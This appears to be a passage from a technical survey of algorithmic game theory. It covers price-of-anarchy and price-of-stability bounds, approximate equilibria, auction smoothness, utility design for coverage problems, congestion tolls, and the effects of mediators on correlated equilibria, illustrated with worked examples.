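The bad equilibrium in the three-player game is a poor prediction of how people would learn to play. A player's larger set never costs less than the smaller one, and it costs more unless both other players are certain to pick their larger sets. Piliouras and colleagues prove that under gradient-like learning rules, play moves away from this equilibrium. A toll of 0.01 on each smaller set would make every player strictly prefer to stay at the equilibrium, and the ratio would still be near 5/2. Even then, Piliouras and colleagues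 argue, play would reach the equilibrium from only a negligible share of starting points. A designer who judges a mechanism by its worst equilibrium must still count this one.

The 5/2 bound depends on the assumption that β, the constant in each road's cost formula, is not negative. Suppose player 1 can use road a, or roads b and c, and player 2 can use road b, or roads a and c. Roads a and b each have a cost of 0.01 for a lone user and 1.01 per player for two. Road c has a cost of 0.01 for a lone user and 0.90 per player for two. If both players take their single roads, each has a cost of 0.01. If both take their pairs, each has a cost of 0.91, and switching alone would raise it to 1.01, so this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 91 times the optimum, even though every road's cost is positive and rises with use. The bound doesn't apply because the formula for road a is x − 0.99, so β is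 negative. Piliouras and colleagues prove that without the restriction on β, the ratio has no upper limit.

### What a tolerance does to the worst and best equilibrium

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, measure the tolerance as a percentage, so ε = 0.1 means that a player's cost may be up to 10 per cent higher than it would be after switching. They prefer this to a fixed amount because the price of anarchy is a ratio, which shouldn't change when all costs are multiplied by the same number.

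With this kind of tolerance, the second step of the proof gains a factor of 1 + ε. The bound becomes

(1 + ε)λ/(1 − (1 + ε)μ),

which is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for the parameters 5/3 and 1/3. These parameters are the best choice only up to ε = 1/3. At ε = 1 they give 10, while 11/5 and 1/5 give 7.33. The general formula is

(1 + ε)(z² + 3z + 1)/(2z − ε),

where z is the largest whole number for which z²/(z + 1) is at most 1 + ε. Christodoulou and colleagues construct games that attain it for every positive ε.

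For the best equilibrium, the price of stability is at most (1 + √3)/(ε + √3) when ε is at most 1. Some games nearly reach this bound, and match it at ε = 0 and ε = 1.

| Tolerance | Price of anarchy | Price of stability (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 10 per cent | 2.89 | 1.49 |
| 33⅓ per cent | 4.00 | 1.32 |
| 100 per cent | 7.33 | 1.00 |

A 10 per cent tolerance raises the worst-case ratio by about 16 per cent and lowers the bound on the best-case ratio by about 5 per cent. At a 100 per cent tolerance, the optimum is always an approximate equilibrium.

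The bound on the price of stability needs a different proof, because smoothness doesn't identify the best equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues use a potential function, which assigns each outcome a number. If no player can lower that number by switching alone, the outcome is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium. Their function is half the total cost plus a second term that shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 1 the second term vanishes, so the outcome with the lowest total cost also minimises the potential and is therefore an ε-equilibrium.

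The tolerance has a similar effect with a continuous crowd, where no single driver's choice changes the traffic. All exact equilibria have the same cost, which is at most 4/3 of the optimum. For a tolerance ε of up to 100 per cent, the price of anarchy rises to 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε) and the price of stability falls to 4/((3 − ε)(1 + ε)). At 10 per cent these are about 1.52 and 1.25, so a designer has to worry about which equilibrium the drivers reach, unlike in the exact model.

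### Auctions and private information

Payments complicate the picture, because a bidder's loss may be the seller's gain. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, count the seller's revenue R as part of welfare and define a separate kind of smoothness for mechanisms. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the players value and whatever they do, they have deviations whose payoffs add up to at least λ·OPT − μ·R. In an equilibrium, the players' payoffs add up to at least this much as well, and adding the revenue gives

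W ≥ λ·OPT + (1 − μ)·R.

If μ is at most 1, welfare is at least λ·OPT. If μ is larger, the last term is negative, but players who can withdraw never pay more on average than the value they receive, so R is at most W and welfare is at least (λ/μ)·OPT.

A first-price auction sells one item to the highest bidder, who pays her bid. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, explain why its equilibria are hard to compute when bidders' values are distributed differently. Suppose bidder 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and bidder 2's anything from 0 to 2. In the known equilibrium, bidder 1 bids about 0.67 if she values the item at 1, and bidder 2 bids about 0.57 if he values it at 1.5, so the item can go to the bidder who values it less. Nobody has a formula for the equilibrium in most other cases where the distributions differ.

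A smoothness proof needs only one deviation for each bidder, here bidding half her value v. Let p be the highest bid before she deviates. If she wins, she gets v/2, which is at least v/2 − p. If she loses, she gets 0, but p must be at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most 0. Either way, her payoff is at least v/2 − p, and it is never negative. Apply the first bound to the bidder with the highest value, which equals OPT, and the second to everyone else. The payoffs from deviating then add up to at least OPT/2 − p, and p is the revenue. The auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare. If each of n bidders could gain up to ε by deviating, the guarantee falls by nε.

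A random bid gives a better bound. Let the bidder with the highest value, v, draw a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − x), where e is about 2.718, and let the others bid 0. Winning with a bid of x earns her v − x, and multiplying this by the density gives 1. Her expected payoff is therefore at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, the length of the interval from p to (1 − 1/e)v. This raises the guarantee from 50 to about 63 per cent.

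The first proof works without change when values are private, because each bidder knows her own value and can therefore calculate half of it. The 63 per cent guarantee also holds for private values, even if they are correlated. Roughgarden and colleagues report that no better guarantee is possible for correlated values. For independent values, they knew only that the best possible guarantee was between 63 and 87 per cent. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the exact figure.

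In other mechanisms, the right deviation depends on what the others want, which a player may not know. Suppose several items are on sale and each bidder wants only one. She would like to bid on the item that she gets in the best allocation, but that depends on everyone's values. Syrgkanis and Tardos let her draw imaginary values for the others from the known distributions, then deviate as though these were real. If values are independent, the bound survives on average. If they are correlated, it can fail completely as the numbers of bidders and items grow. (For valid utility games with independent private information, Fujii extends the guarantee of one half to equilibria with a mediator.)

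A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, isn't smooth. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0.01. If bidder 2 bids 5 and bidder 1 bids 0, bidder 2 wins and pays nothing. Bidder 1 would have to pay 5 to win, so she keeps her bid at 0, and welfare is 1 per cent of the optimum. The same auction also has an equilibrium in which both bid their true values and the item goes to the bidder who values it most. A designer who expects the best equilibrium would therefore choose the second-price auction, while one who plans for the worst would choose the first-price. Good guarantees for second-price auctions require assuming that nobody bids more than an item is worth to her.

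### What survives when mechanisms run side by side

Sellers usually can't coordinate their auctions, and a bidder may take part in many at once. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that if each mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth, then running them simultaneously is also (λ, μ)-smooth, provided that the players' valuations have no complements across mechanisms. This condition rules out a buyer who wants a left shoe only if she also wins the right one. More exactly, each valuation must be the maximum of several additive valuations, each of which adds up a separate value for each item. A buyer who wants only one item qualifies, since her valuation is the maximum of additive valuations that each give value to a single item.

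To prove this, we use an additive valuation that equals a player's value for her share of the best allocation and never overstates her value for anything else. In each auction, she can then use the deviation that would work if that auction were the only one. Adding up the inequalities from the separate auctions gives the inequality for the whole market. Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore keep their 63 per cent guarantee without any seller needing to know about the others.

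Roughgarden and colleagues describe a market that comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Each of n bidders values any one of n items at 1 and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, they all choose an item at random and randomise their bids. Two bidders choose the same item half the time, so expected welfare is 3/2 out of a possible 2. As n grows, the expected share of items that receive a bid falls towards 1 − 1/e. Pure equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions are efficient when each bidder wants only one item and knows everyone's values, so all the inefficiency in this kind of market comes from randomising.

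If the auctions run in sequence, a player may want to follow her usual strategy until the right item comes up and deviate only then. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that if players value only the best item they win, the combined mechanism is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth, which halves the guarantee for first-price auctions, to about 32 per cent. Because the deviation depends on what the player was going to do, the proof covers correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated ones.

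### When is the bound loose?

A smoothness proof applies the equilibrium condition to only one deviation per player, then requires an inequality that holds at every outcome. Roughgarden reports a result of his with Nadav that, for a given a*, the bound from the best parameters equals the ratio at the worst distribution over outcomes under which the players would not gain in total, on average, by each switching alone to their action in a*.

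In the A/B game, for example, suppose both players choose B half the time and they choose different actions the other half. When both are at B, switching to A alone would lower each player's payoff by 1. When they differ, the one at B would gain 2 by switching to A. These gains and losses cancel on average, and the expected total payoff is 1, which equals the smoothness bound. If each player is equally likely to be the one at B when they differ, this isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because either player could raise her expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 by always choosing B.

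Roughgarden proves that this loss disappears in the worst case for congestion games with any given set of non-negative, non-decreasing cost functions. Some of these games have pure equilibria whose ratios equal or come arbitrarily close to the best smoothness bound for the class, so allowing randomised or correlated play can't raise the class's worst ratio. The bound of one half for valid utility games is tight in the same sense. An individual game may still do much better than the bound for its class.

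In other classes, smoothness bounds are too loose for pure equilibria. When players all choose among the same parallel links and costs are linear, pure equilibria cost at most 4/3 of the optimum. In the earlier example with four players and six resources, every pure equilibrium is optimal, because each player has a resource to herself and incurs a cost of 1. In the mixed equilibrium where each player picks a resource at random, each incurs an average cost of 3/2. A smoothness bound covers both kinds of equilibrium, so it can't be lower than 3/2. Researchers therefore had to use properties specific to pure equilibria to prove the 4/3 bound.

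Smoothness can also fail. In some models of network formation, each player chooses which links to build, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network splits into separate parts. A player who switches alone to her part of the best network may disconnect the current one. The sum of costs after switching is then infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness inequality. Other proofs still give useful bounds for pure equilibria in these models.

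The first step of the proof also limits the method to objectives where the designer's payoff is at least the sum of the players' payoffs, or her cost is at most the sum of their costs. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's heaviest load doesn't fit, and its worst-case ratio differs between pure and mixed equilibria. In the example where a leader loses whatever her two followers earn, a guarantee that the followers earn a lot only guarantees that she loses a lot. The linear-programming certificate can handle such objectives because it works with u₀ directly.

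Even a designer who cares about the players' total payoff needs a common unit to measure it. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 100 changes nobody's behaviour, but it can change the optimum and the price of anarchy. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) avoids this problem by using a weighted product of the players' utilities instead of their sum. It replaces the smoothness inequality with one in product form, and its bounds still cover coarse correlated equilibria.

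## Can rules be chosen to maximise the price-of-anarchy guarantee?

In the earlier example with two towns, each player earned exactly what her presence added to the total, and the worst equilibrium reached only half the optimum. A designer who controls the rewards may be able to raise that figure by changing them. Engineers call this utility design. The designer sets the rule for rewarding each user of a shared resource without knowing who will play or which resources they can reach, so she judges the rule by its worst equilibrium across a class of games.

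Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, show that a linear program finds the rule with the best price-of-anarchy guarantee. In their model, when j players use a resource of value v, the resource adds v·w(j) to the total welfare W, and each of those players earns v·f(j). The function w describes the problem, and the designer chooses f. For example, if drones watch the edge of a wildfire and a second drone on the same stretch adds nothing, then w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1. This is called a coverage problem. The rewards influence what the players do but don't count towards W. For drones, a reward is only a number in their software and costs nothing.

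### A linear program for the best rule

Take any equilibrium and compare it with the optimum, one resource at a time. Let a be the number of players who use the resource only in the equilibrium, b the number who use it only in the optimum, and x the number who use it in both. The designer's problem is to

minimise μ

subject to w(b + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ μ·w(a + x)

for all non-negative whole numbers a, x and b whose sum is between 1 and n. Here n is the largest possible number of players, and w(0) = f(0) = f(n + 1) = 0. The unknowns are μ and the rewards f(1), …, f(n).

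The term w(b + x) is what the resource contributes to the optimum, and w(a + x) is what it contributes in the equilibrium. The two terms with f cover what happens when each player considers switching alone to her part of the optimum. The a players who would leave the resource would each give up f(a + x), and the b players who would join it would each earn f(a + x + 1). Multiplying each constraint by the resource's value and adding up over all resources gives

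OPT + (players' total loss from switching alone) ≤ μ·W.

In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the total loss from switching is at least zero and W is at least OPT/μ. The rule's guarantee is therefore 1/μ.

Paccagnan and colleagues prove that this guarantee is exact for pure equilibria, even though the argument uses only the sum of the players' incentives, in which one player's loss could offset another's gain. An adversary can arrange copies of the resources in a circle and give each player the same pattern of choices, shifted one place from the previous player's. All players then lose the same amount by switching, so if these losses sum to zero or more, no player gains. The inequality also holds at every outcome, so averaging it extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria, as in a smoothness proof.

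With a tolerance of ε, the guarantee falls to (OPT − nε)/μ, much as in a smoothness proof. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the exact equilibria, but it cuts the effect of the tolerance to a tenth.

In the A/B game, choosing the promise and the multipliers together led to a bilinear problem because the mediator added her promise to payoffs she didn't control. Here the designer sets the whole reward, so the multiplier on the players' incentives appears only in a product with f. Treating that product as a single unknown keeps the program linear. The program has n + 1 unknowns, and about 2n² of the constraints are enough.

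For a coverage problem with two players, three constraints settle the answer.

| a, x, b | Use of the resource | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Nobody uses it, but one player should | 1 ≤ f(1) |
| 1, 0, 1 | One player uses it, but the other should | 1 + f(1) − f(2) ≤ μ |
| 1, 1, 0 | Both use it, but only one should | 1 + f(2) ≤ μ |

Adding the two constraints that contain μ gives 2 + f(1) ≤ 2μ. Since f(1) is at least 1, μ is at least 3/2. The solution is f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1/2, which guarantees 2/3 of the optimum. The best rule balances two effects of a higher reward for sharing, which makes it easier for a player to push out someone who is needed elsewhere but also encourages crowding.

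In the bad equilibrium of the two-town game, player 1 served X and player 2 stayed at home. With f(2) = 1/2, player 2 gains by joining her at X. Player 1's reward then falls to 1/2, so she leaves for Y, where she earns 1, and the optimum is the only equilibrium left.

### Coverage with any number of players

The marginal-contribution rule pays each player what she adds to the total, W. In a coverage problem, it pays 1 to a lone user and nothing to anyone who shares. Paying every player all of W gives the same incentives, because under either rule a player who switches changes her reward by exactly the change in W. Both rules guarantee only half the optimum.

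*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives formulas for the worst and the best equilibrium when each player covers one resource and at most k players can reach any resource. The formulas assume that f(1) = 1 and that f never rises with the number of users. The price of anarchy is then 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of (k − 1)·f(k) and the values of j·f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to k − 1. The price of stability is 1/(1 + s), where s is the largest value of (j − 1)·f(j) for j up to k.

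The table applies these formulas to three rules. An equal-shares rule divides the resource's value among its users. Martin Gairing devised the rule with the best price of anarchy, and its rewards depend on k.

| Rule | f(1), f(2), f(3) for k = 3 | Worst and best equilibrium, k = 3 | Worst and best equilibrium, no limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 and 1 | 0.50 and 1 |
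| Equal shares | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Gairing's rule | 1, 3/7, 2/7 | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.63 and 0.63 |

With no limit on k, Gairing's rule is

f(j) = (j − 1)!/(e − 1) × (e − 1/0! − 1/1! − … − 1/(j − 1)!),

which pays 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and so on. It guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 per cent. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for the standard coverage problem unless P = NP, even if it controls every player.

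A designer who relied on smoothness would miss this rule. A smoothness proof requires the rewards to add up to at most W, and any shortfall weakens the guarantee it gives. Paccagnan and colleagues show that the method therefore always favours equal shares, which add up to exactly W, and that it can't certify more than one half for any rule in coverage problems. Gairing's rule gives two users a total of only 0.836, and the linear program accounts for this shortfall.

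Other problems allow better guarantees. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, consider resources to which each extra user adds value, but no more than the user before. The curvature c, which is 1 minus the ratio of the last user's addition to the first user's, measures how much these additions shrink. The best rule guarantees 1 − c/e. In a coverage problem c is 1. If the last user adds half as much as the first, c is 1/2 and the guarantee rises to about 82 per cent.

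### Taxes in congestion games

In a congestion game, the designer can add a tax to each resource, and the players respond to the sum of the cost and the tax. She wants to keep the total cost low, excluding taxes. A local tax depends only on the resource's own cost function and its number of users. A global tax can also depend on the rest of the network and on where everyone wants to go.

Economists' standard remedy for congestion is the marginal-cost tax, which charges each driver for the cost she imposes on the others. When no single driver affects the traffic, the tax makes every equilibrium optimal. With a finite number of drivers, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that the worst case is worse with this tax than with no tax. For affine costs, which have the form αx + β, the tax raises the price of anarchy from 5/2 to 3.

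An example with two drivers shows how. Driver 1 can use road a, or roads b and c. Driver 2 can use road b, or roads a and d. Roads a and b cost each user 1 if she is alone and 2 if she shares, and roads c and d always cost 2. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when both drivers take their single roads. If both take their pairs, each has a cost of 3 and the total is 6. Without a tax, driver 1 would then switch to road a, which she would share with driver 2 at a cost of 2. The marginal-cost tax adds 1 for each driver on a shared road, so switching now costs her 3 as well. The same is true for driver 2, so neither gains by switching and the outcome with total cost 6 becomes an equilibrium.

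Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local tax with a linear program like the one for rewards. Take two drivers and roads where each driver's cost equals the number of drivers on the road. The best tax leaves a lone driver's cost at 1 but lowers the cost to each of two drivers who share a road from 2 to 1.4. The designer could do this by refunding 0.6 to each of them. If she can't pay refunds, she can multiply every perceived cost by 5/3, which leaves the drivers' choices unchanged. A lone driver then pays a toll of 2/3, and two drivers who share pay 1/3 each. The price of anarchy for two drivers falls from 2 to 5/3.

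With any number of drivers, the best local toll brings the price of anarchy for affine costs down to 2.012. A toll that doesn't vary with traffic is simpler to run and achieves 2.15. The gap between the two widens when costs rise steeply. If costs can grow with the fourth power of traffic, the price of anarchy is 268 with no toll, 89 with the best fixed toll and 55 with the best toll that varies.

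Global taxes do only slightly better. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) gives an efficient way to compute global taxes that bring the price of anarchy as close as desired to 2 for affine costs and to 5 for quadratic costs. It also proves that finding an outcome guaranteed to cost less than these multiples of the optimum is NP-hard, even for a planner who can dictate every move. Unless P = NP, no other intervention computable in polynomial time has a better worst case.

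The limit for a cost function ℓ is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

E[P·ℓ(P)] / (x·ℓ(x)),

where P is a random number of users with a Poisson distribution and mean x. It compares a resource that always has x users with one that has x users only on average. For ℓ(x) = x the ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. The limit is much lower if crowding matters little. If α is at most a tenth of α + β on every road, it is 1.1.

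### The price of a better worst case

In the coverage table, Gairing's rule had the best price of anarchy, 0.63, but its price of stability was also 0.63, while the marginal-contribution rule had a price of stability of 1. Taxes show the same pattern, though their figures are multiples of the optimal cost, so lower is better.

| Tax | Affine: worst equilibrium | Affine: best equilibrium | Quadratic: worst equilibrium | Quadratic: best equilibrium |
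|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 1.58 | 9.58 | 2.36 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 1.00 |
| Best local tax for the worst case | 2.01 | 2.01 | 5.10 | 5.10 |

In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023) prove that the local tax with the lowest price of anarchy has a price of stability equal to its price of anarchy if costs are convex and never fall as use increases.

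This happens because incentives that break up bad equilibria can also draw players away from good outcomes. Suppose driver 1 has to use a road that costs each driver x when x drivers use it, and driver 2 can use the same road or a private one that costs 1.41. With no tax, sharing would cost driver 2 2, so she takes the private road and the total is 2.41, which is optimal. Under the best local tax for two drivers, sharing seems to cost her only 1.4, so she joins driver 1 and the total rises to 4. This is the only equilibrium, so it is both the best and the worst, and its ratio to the optimum is close to the 5/3 that the tax guarantees. Chandan and colleagues use a game with the same structure, but more drivers, in their proof.

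Coverage problems work the same way. Suppose j players can share a resource worth 1, and all but one of them also have a private alternative worth slightly less than f(j). Each would rather share, so the total is 1 in the only equilibrium. In the optimum, those j − 1 players take their alternatives, for a total of nearly 1 + (j − 1)·f(j). The marginal-contribution rule avoids this by giving players nothing for sharing, but it then cannot move a player off a resource that someone else could cover.

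Between the extremes, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate the best price of stability a designer can achieve for each price of anarchy she requires. For large k, their formula gives these figures.

| Required price of anarchy | Best possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | 0.632 |

The last improvement in the worst case, from 0.60 to 0.632, adds about 3 percentage points but lowers the best case by about 12. A designer who stops at 0.60 can also use a very simple rule, which gives 1 to a lone user, 1/3 to each of two users and nothing to users in larger groups.

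For congestion games, Chandan and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on this frontier that meet only at its two ends. The bounds still show that a designer can do better than leaving costs untaxed. With affine costs, some local tax keeps the price of anarchy at 2.5 and lowers the price of stability from 1.58 to 1.42 or less. Another keeps the price of stability at 1.58 and lowers the price of anarchy to 2.38. With fourth-power costs, a designer can cut the price of anarchy from 268 to 89 without raising the price of stability. Whether global taxes face a similar trade-off is an open question.

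These pairs of figures can make a rule look worse than it is in any single game, because the two worst cases may come from different games. Chandan and colleagues prove that, without taxes, any affine game with a price of anarchy of 2.5 has an optimal equilibrium, as the earlier game with three players and six resources does, so no such game also has a price of stability of 1.58. In the 100,000 random four-player games they generated, those with a high price of anarchy tended to have a low price of stability. But under the tax that minimises the price of anarchy, a single game attains both worst cases, and its players have no better equilibrium to move to.

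### What the players know

The coverage trade-off assumes that a player's reward depends only on the value of her resource and how many others use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that one more piece of information removes it. Each player compares two numbers:

- the value of the best resource she could take that no other player covers
- the value of the best uncovered resource that she could help to fill by setting off a chain of moves, in which she takes over someone's resource, that player takes over another's, and so on.

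If the first number is at least as large as the second, the marginal-contribution rule sets her reward; otherwise, Gairing's rule does. With this combined rule, the worst equilibrium has at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal value, and the best equilibrium is optimal.

The game with two towns shows why this works. When player 1 serves X and player 2 stays at home, player 2 has no uncovered town within reach, but by moving to X she could free player 1 to serve Y. Gairing's rule therefore rewards her for joining. Player 1 can reach Y, so the marginal-contribution rule applies to her. It gives her nothing for sharing X, and she moves to Y. If player 2 had a small town of her own to serve and player 1 had nowhere else to go, the marginal-contribution rule would apply to player 2 and keep her from joining player 1 at X.

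Players may also know less than the basic model assumes. For instance, a drone's radio link could fail, or an opponent could jam it. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extends the linear program to networks in which each player sees the choices of only some of the others. Players are grouped into classes that see, and are seen by, the same players, and the designer chooses a separate reward function for each class.

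In coverage problems, one blind player, who sees nobody else's choice, is enough to remove the advantage of Gairing's rule. With κ blind players out of n, the marginal-contribution rule has a price of anarchy of 1/(1 + κ), or 1/n if all are blind. Singh and colleagues solved their program for 15 players and found that no rule beats the marginal-contribution rule once κ is at least 1. One blind player therefore lowers the best guarantee from about 63 per cent to 50 per cent, and four lower it to 20 per cent.

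A blind player's reward can't depend on how many others share her resource, so the designer can't reward her for leaving a crowded one. Suppose each of κ blind players can serve X or a town of her own, and one sighted player can serve only X or stay at home. X and each town are worth 1. The blind players may all serve X, since each expects the same reward there as in her own town. The total value is then 1, while the optimum is κ + 1.

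The loss can be much smaller if extra users still add value. Singh and colleagues also tested resources whose value grows with the square root of the number of users. They took the best rule for 15 players who see everyone and kept it after some or all of the players went blind or lost all contact. Its guarantee stayed close to that of the best rule for each damaged network. In this setting, a designer who can't predict which links will fail could therefore use the full-information rule and lose little of the guarantee.

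Limited sight can also leave a game with no pure equilibrium. Singh and colleagues point out that their guarantee, stated for pure equilibria, is then uninformative. But the same averaging argument extends the bound to mixed equilibria, which always exist in finite games.

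## Can a mediator's recommendations make the worst outcome worse?

A mediator who only gives private advice does not change the payoffs, but she does change which outcomes are stable. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the best correlated equilibrium is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium, and the worst correlated equilibrium is at least as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium.

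### Both effects in one game

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, adapt an example from Robert Aumann, the economist who introduced correlated equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

(Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are pure Nash equilibria, each with a total payoff of 6. In the only other Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each of their two actions with probability 1/2, and the expected total is 5. The highest possible total is 8, at (Down, Left), but either player would gain 1 by switching actions alone.

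A mediator can bring about (Down, Left) a third of the time. She picks (Up, Left), (Down, Left) or (Down, Right) with equal probability and tells each player only his own part. If the row player hears "Up", he knows that the column player will go Left, so he obeys and earns 5 instead of 4. If he hears "Down", Left and Right are equally likely, so both of his actions earn 2.5 on average and he has no reason to disobey. The column player is in the same position. The total averages 20/3, or about 6.67, which is higher than in any Nash equilibrium.

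Now suppose the mediator replaces (Down, Left) in her lottery with (Up, Right), where both players earn nothing. A player who hears "Up" now earns 2.5 on average by either obeying or switching, and one who hears "Down" earns 1 by obeying and 0 by switching. Both players still obey, but their total payoff averages only 4. The total ranges from 5 to 6 across the game's Nash equilibria and from 4 to 20/3 across its correlated equilibria.

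A mediator who uses the good lottery can still end up with the lower figure if both players do the opposite of what she recommends. Her three recommendations then lead to (Down, Right), (Up, Right) and (Up, Left), which is the bad lottery. Neither player gains by obeying while the other does the opposite, so this is also an equilibrium. Judged by its worst equilibrium, the best mediator's mechanism therefore scores 4, compared with 5 for a mediator who says nothing.

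Both figures fall if each player may miss an average gain of up to ε. A mediator's lottery can then bring the total down to 4 − 4ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 3.6, compared with about 4.29 for the worst ε-equilibrium in which the players randomise independently.

Public announcements are safer than private ones. They can only lead to Nash equilibria, so the average total stays between 5 and 6.

### How much can correlation add?

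Ashlagi and colleagues define two ratios for games with no negative payoffs. The mediation value is the total payoff in the best correlated equilibrium divided by the total in the best Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the highest possible total divided by the total in the best correlated equilibrium, and it measures how much is lost because the mediator can't compel anyone. In Aumann's game, the mediation value is 10/9 and the enforcement value is 6/5.

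With two players and two strategies each, the mediation value never exceeds 4/3, but some games come arbitrarily close to it. Aumann's game is the x = 5 case of a game with payoffs (x, 1) and (0, 0) in the top row and (x − 1, x − 1) and (1, x) in the bottom row. The good lottery has a total payoff of 4x/3 and the best Nash equilibrium has x + 1, so their ratio approaches 4/3 as x grows. At x = 100 the totals are about 133 and 101.

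The enforcement value has no upper limit even in games this small. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always better, so no player will follow advice to cooperate, and the enforcement value is 8/2 = 4. Raising the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for defecting alone can make the enforcement value as large as we like.

The mediation value also has no upper bound once one of the two players has a third strategy or a third player joins. In one three-player game from Ashlagi and colleagues, every player earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium, but a mediator can achieve an average total payoff of 4.25. She tosses a coin to choose between two pairs of actions for players 2 and 3, and hides the result from player 1. Without her, players 2 and 3 can't vary their actions together. If player 1 saw the result, he would adapt to it, and player 2 would then stop cooperating.

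*The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) has an example that is easier to picture. Each person in a large crowd decides whether to go to a bar. Staying at home costs 1. Going costs 2.01 if the bar is empty, nothing if 99 per cent of the crowd goes, and 1 if everyone goes. The average cost in every Nash equilibrium is 1. In the optimum, 99 per cent go, but the people who are supposed to stay at home would rather go too.

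The mediator can solve this by telling everyone to stay at home just under 1 per cent of the time and sending 99 per cent of people to the bar on the other nights. A person told to stay can't tell whether the bar is pleasant or empty. Her average cost would be 1 whether she went or stayed, so she may as well stay. The average cost across everyone falls to about 0.02, a fiftieth of the cost in any Nash equilibrium. In other versions of the game, the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

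No mediator can do harm in this game. Anyone can ignore the advice and stay at home for a cost of 1, so no correlated equilibrium costs a player more than that on average, and every Nash equilibrium costs each player 1 too. A mediator couldn't do harm in the A/B game either, because each player could guarantee herself her worst Nash equilibrium payoff by randomising. In Aumann's game, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of only 1, so a bad mediator may be able to do harm.

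The gains are small in some important classes of games. For congestion games with linear costs, Mitsche and colleagues derive from earlier work that the best mediator improves on the best Nash equilibrium by a factor of at most 1.015.

### How much harm can a mediator do?

Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014), in *The Price of Mediation*, study the other end of the range. They argue that real mediators often rely on rules of thumb, and may be inept or self-interested. Even a competent and well-meaning mediator may end up with a poor equilibrium if she settles for whichever one she can compute. Kearns and colleagues cite a result by Barman and Ligett that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium of a general game with any non-trivial guarantee on the total payoff.

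The price of mediation is the total in the worst correlated equilibrium divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. It is at most 1 for payoffs and at least 1 for costs. For Aumann's game it is 4/5.

With two players, two strategies each and no negative payoffs, the price of mediation is always above 2/3 but can come arbitrarily close to it. The family of games that approaches the mediation value's limit of 4/3 also approaches this limit. At x = 100, the worst Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 100 and the bad lottery has about 67. For non-negative costs, the limit is 2. The limits differ because turning payoffs into non-negative costs means adding a constant, which changes the ratios.

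In larger games, the harm has no upper limit. Bradonjić and colleagues construct a game with two players and three strategies each in which the only Nash equilibrium has a total cost of 0 but a correlated equilibrium has a total cost of 3.6, so the price of mediation is infinite. In games with payoffs instead of costs, the price can be arbitrarily close to 0.

The harm is also unlimited with three players and two strategies each. In one example, two drivers play a version of Chicken in which crashing is very costly, and the third player is a bystander. In the mixed equilibrium each driver drives on with probability 1/100, so they crash once in 10,000 times. A mediator can make them crash about once in 200 times, and they will still obey her. She never tells both drivers to give way, so she almost always tells exactly one of them to drive on. A driver told to drive on still faces only a 1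 per cent chance that the other is driving on too, as in the mixed equilibrium. If a crash is also very costly for the bystander, the mediator raises the total cost almost fifty-fold.

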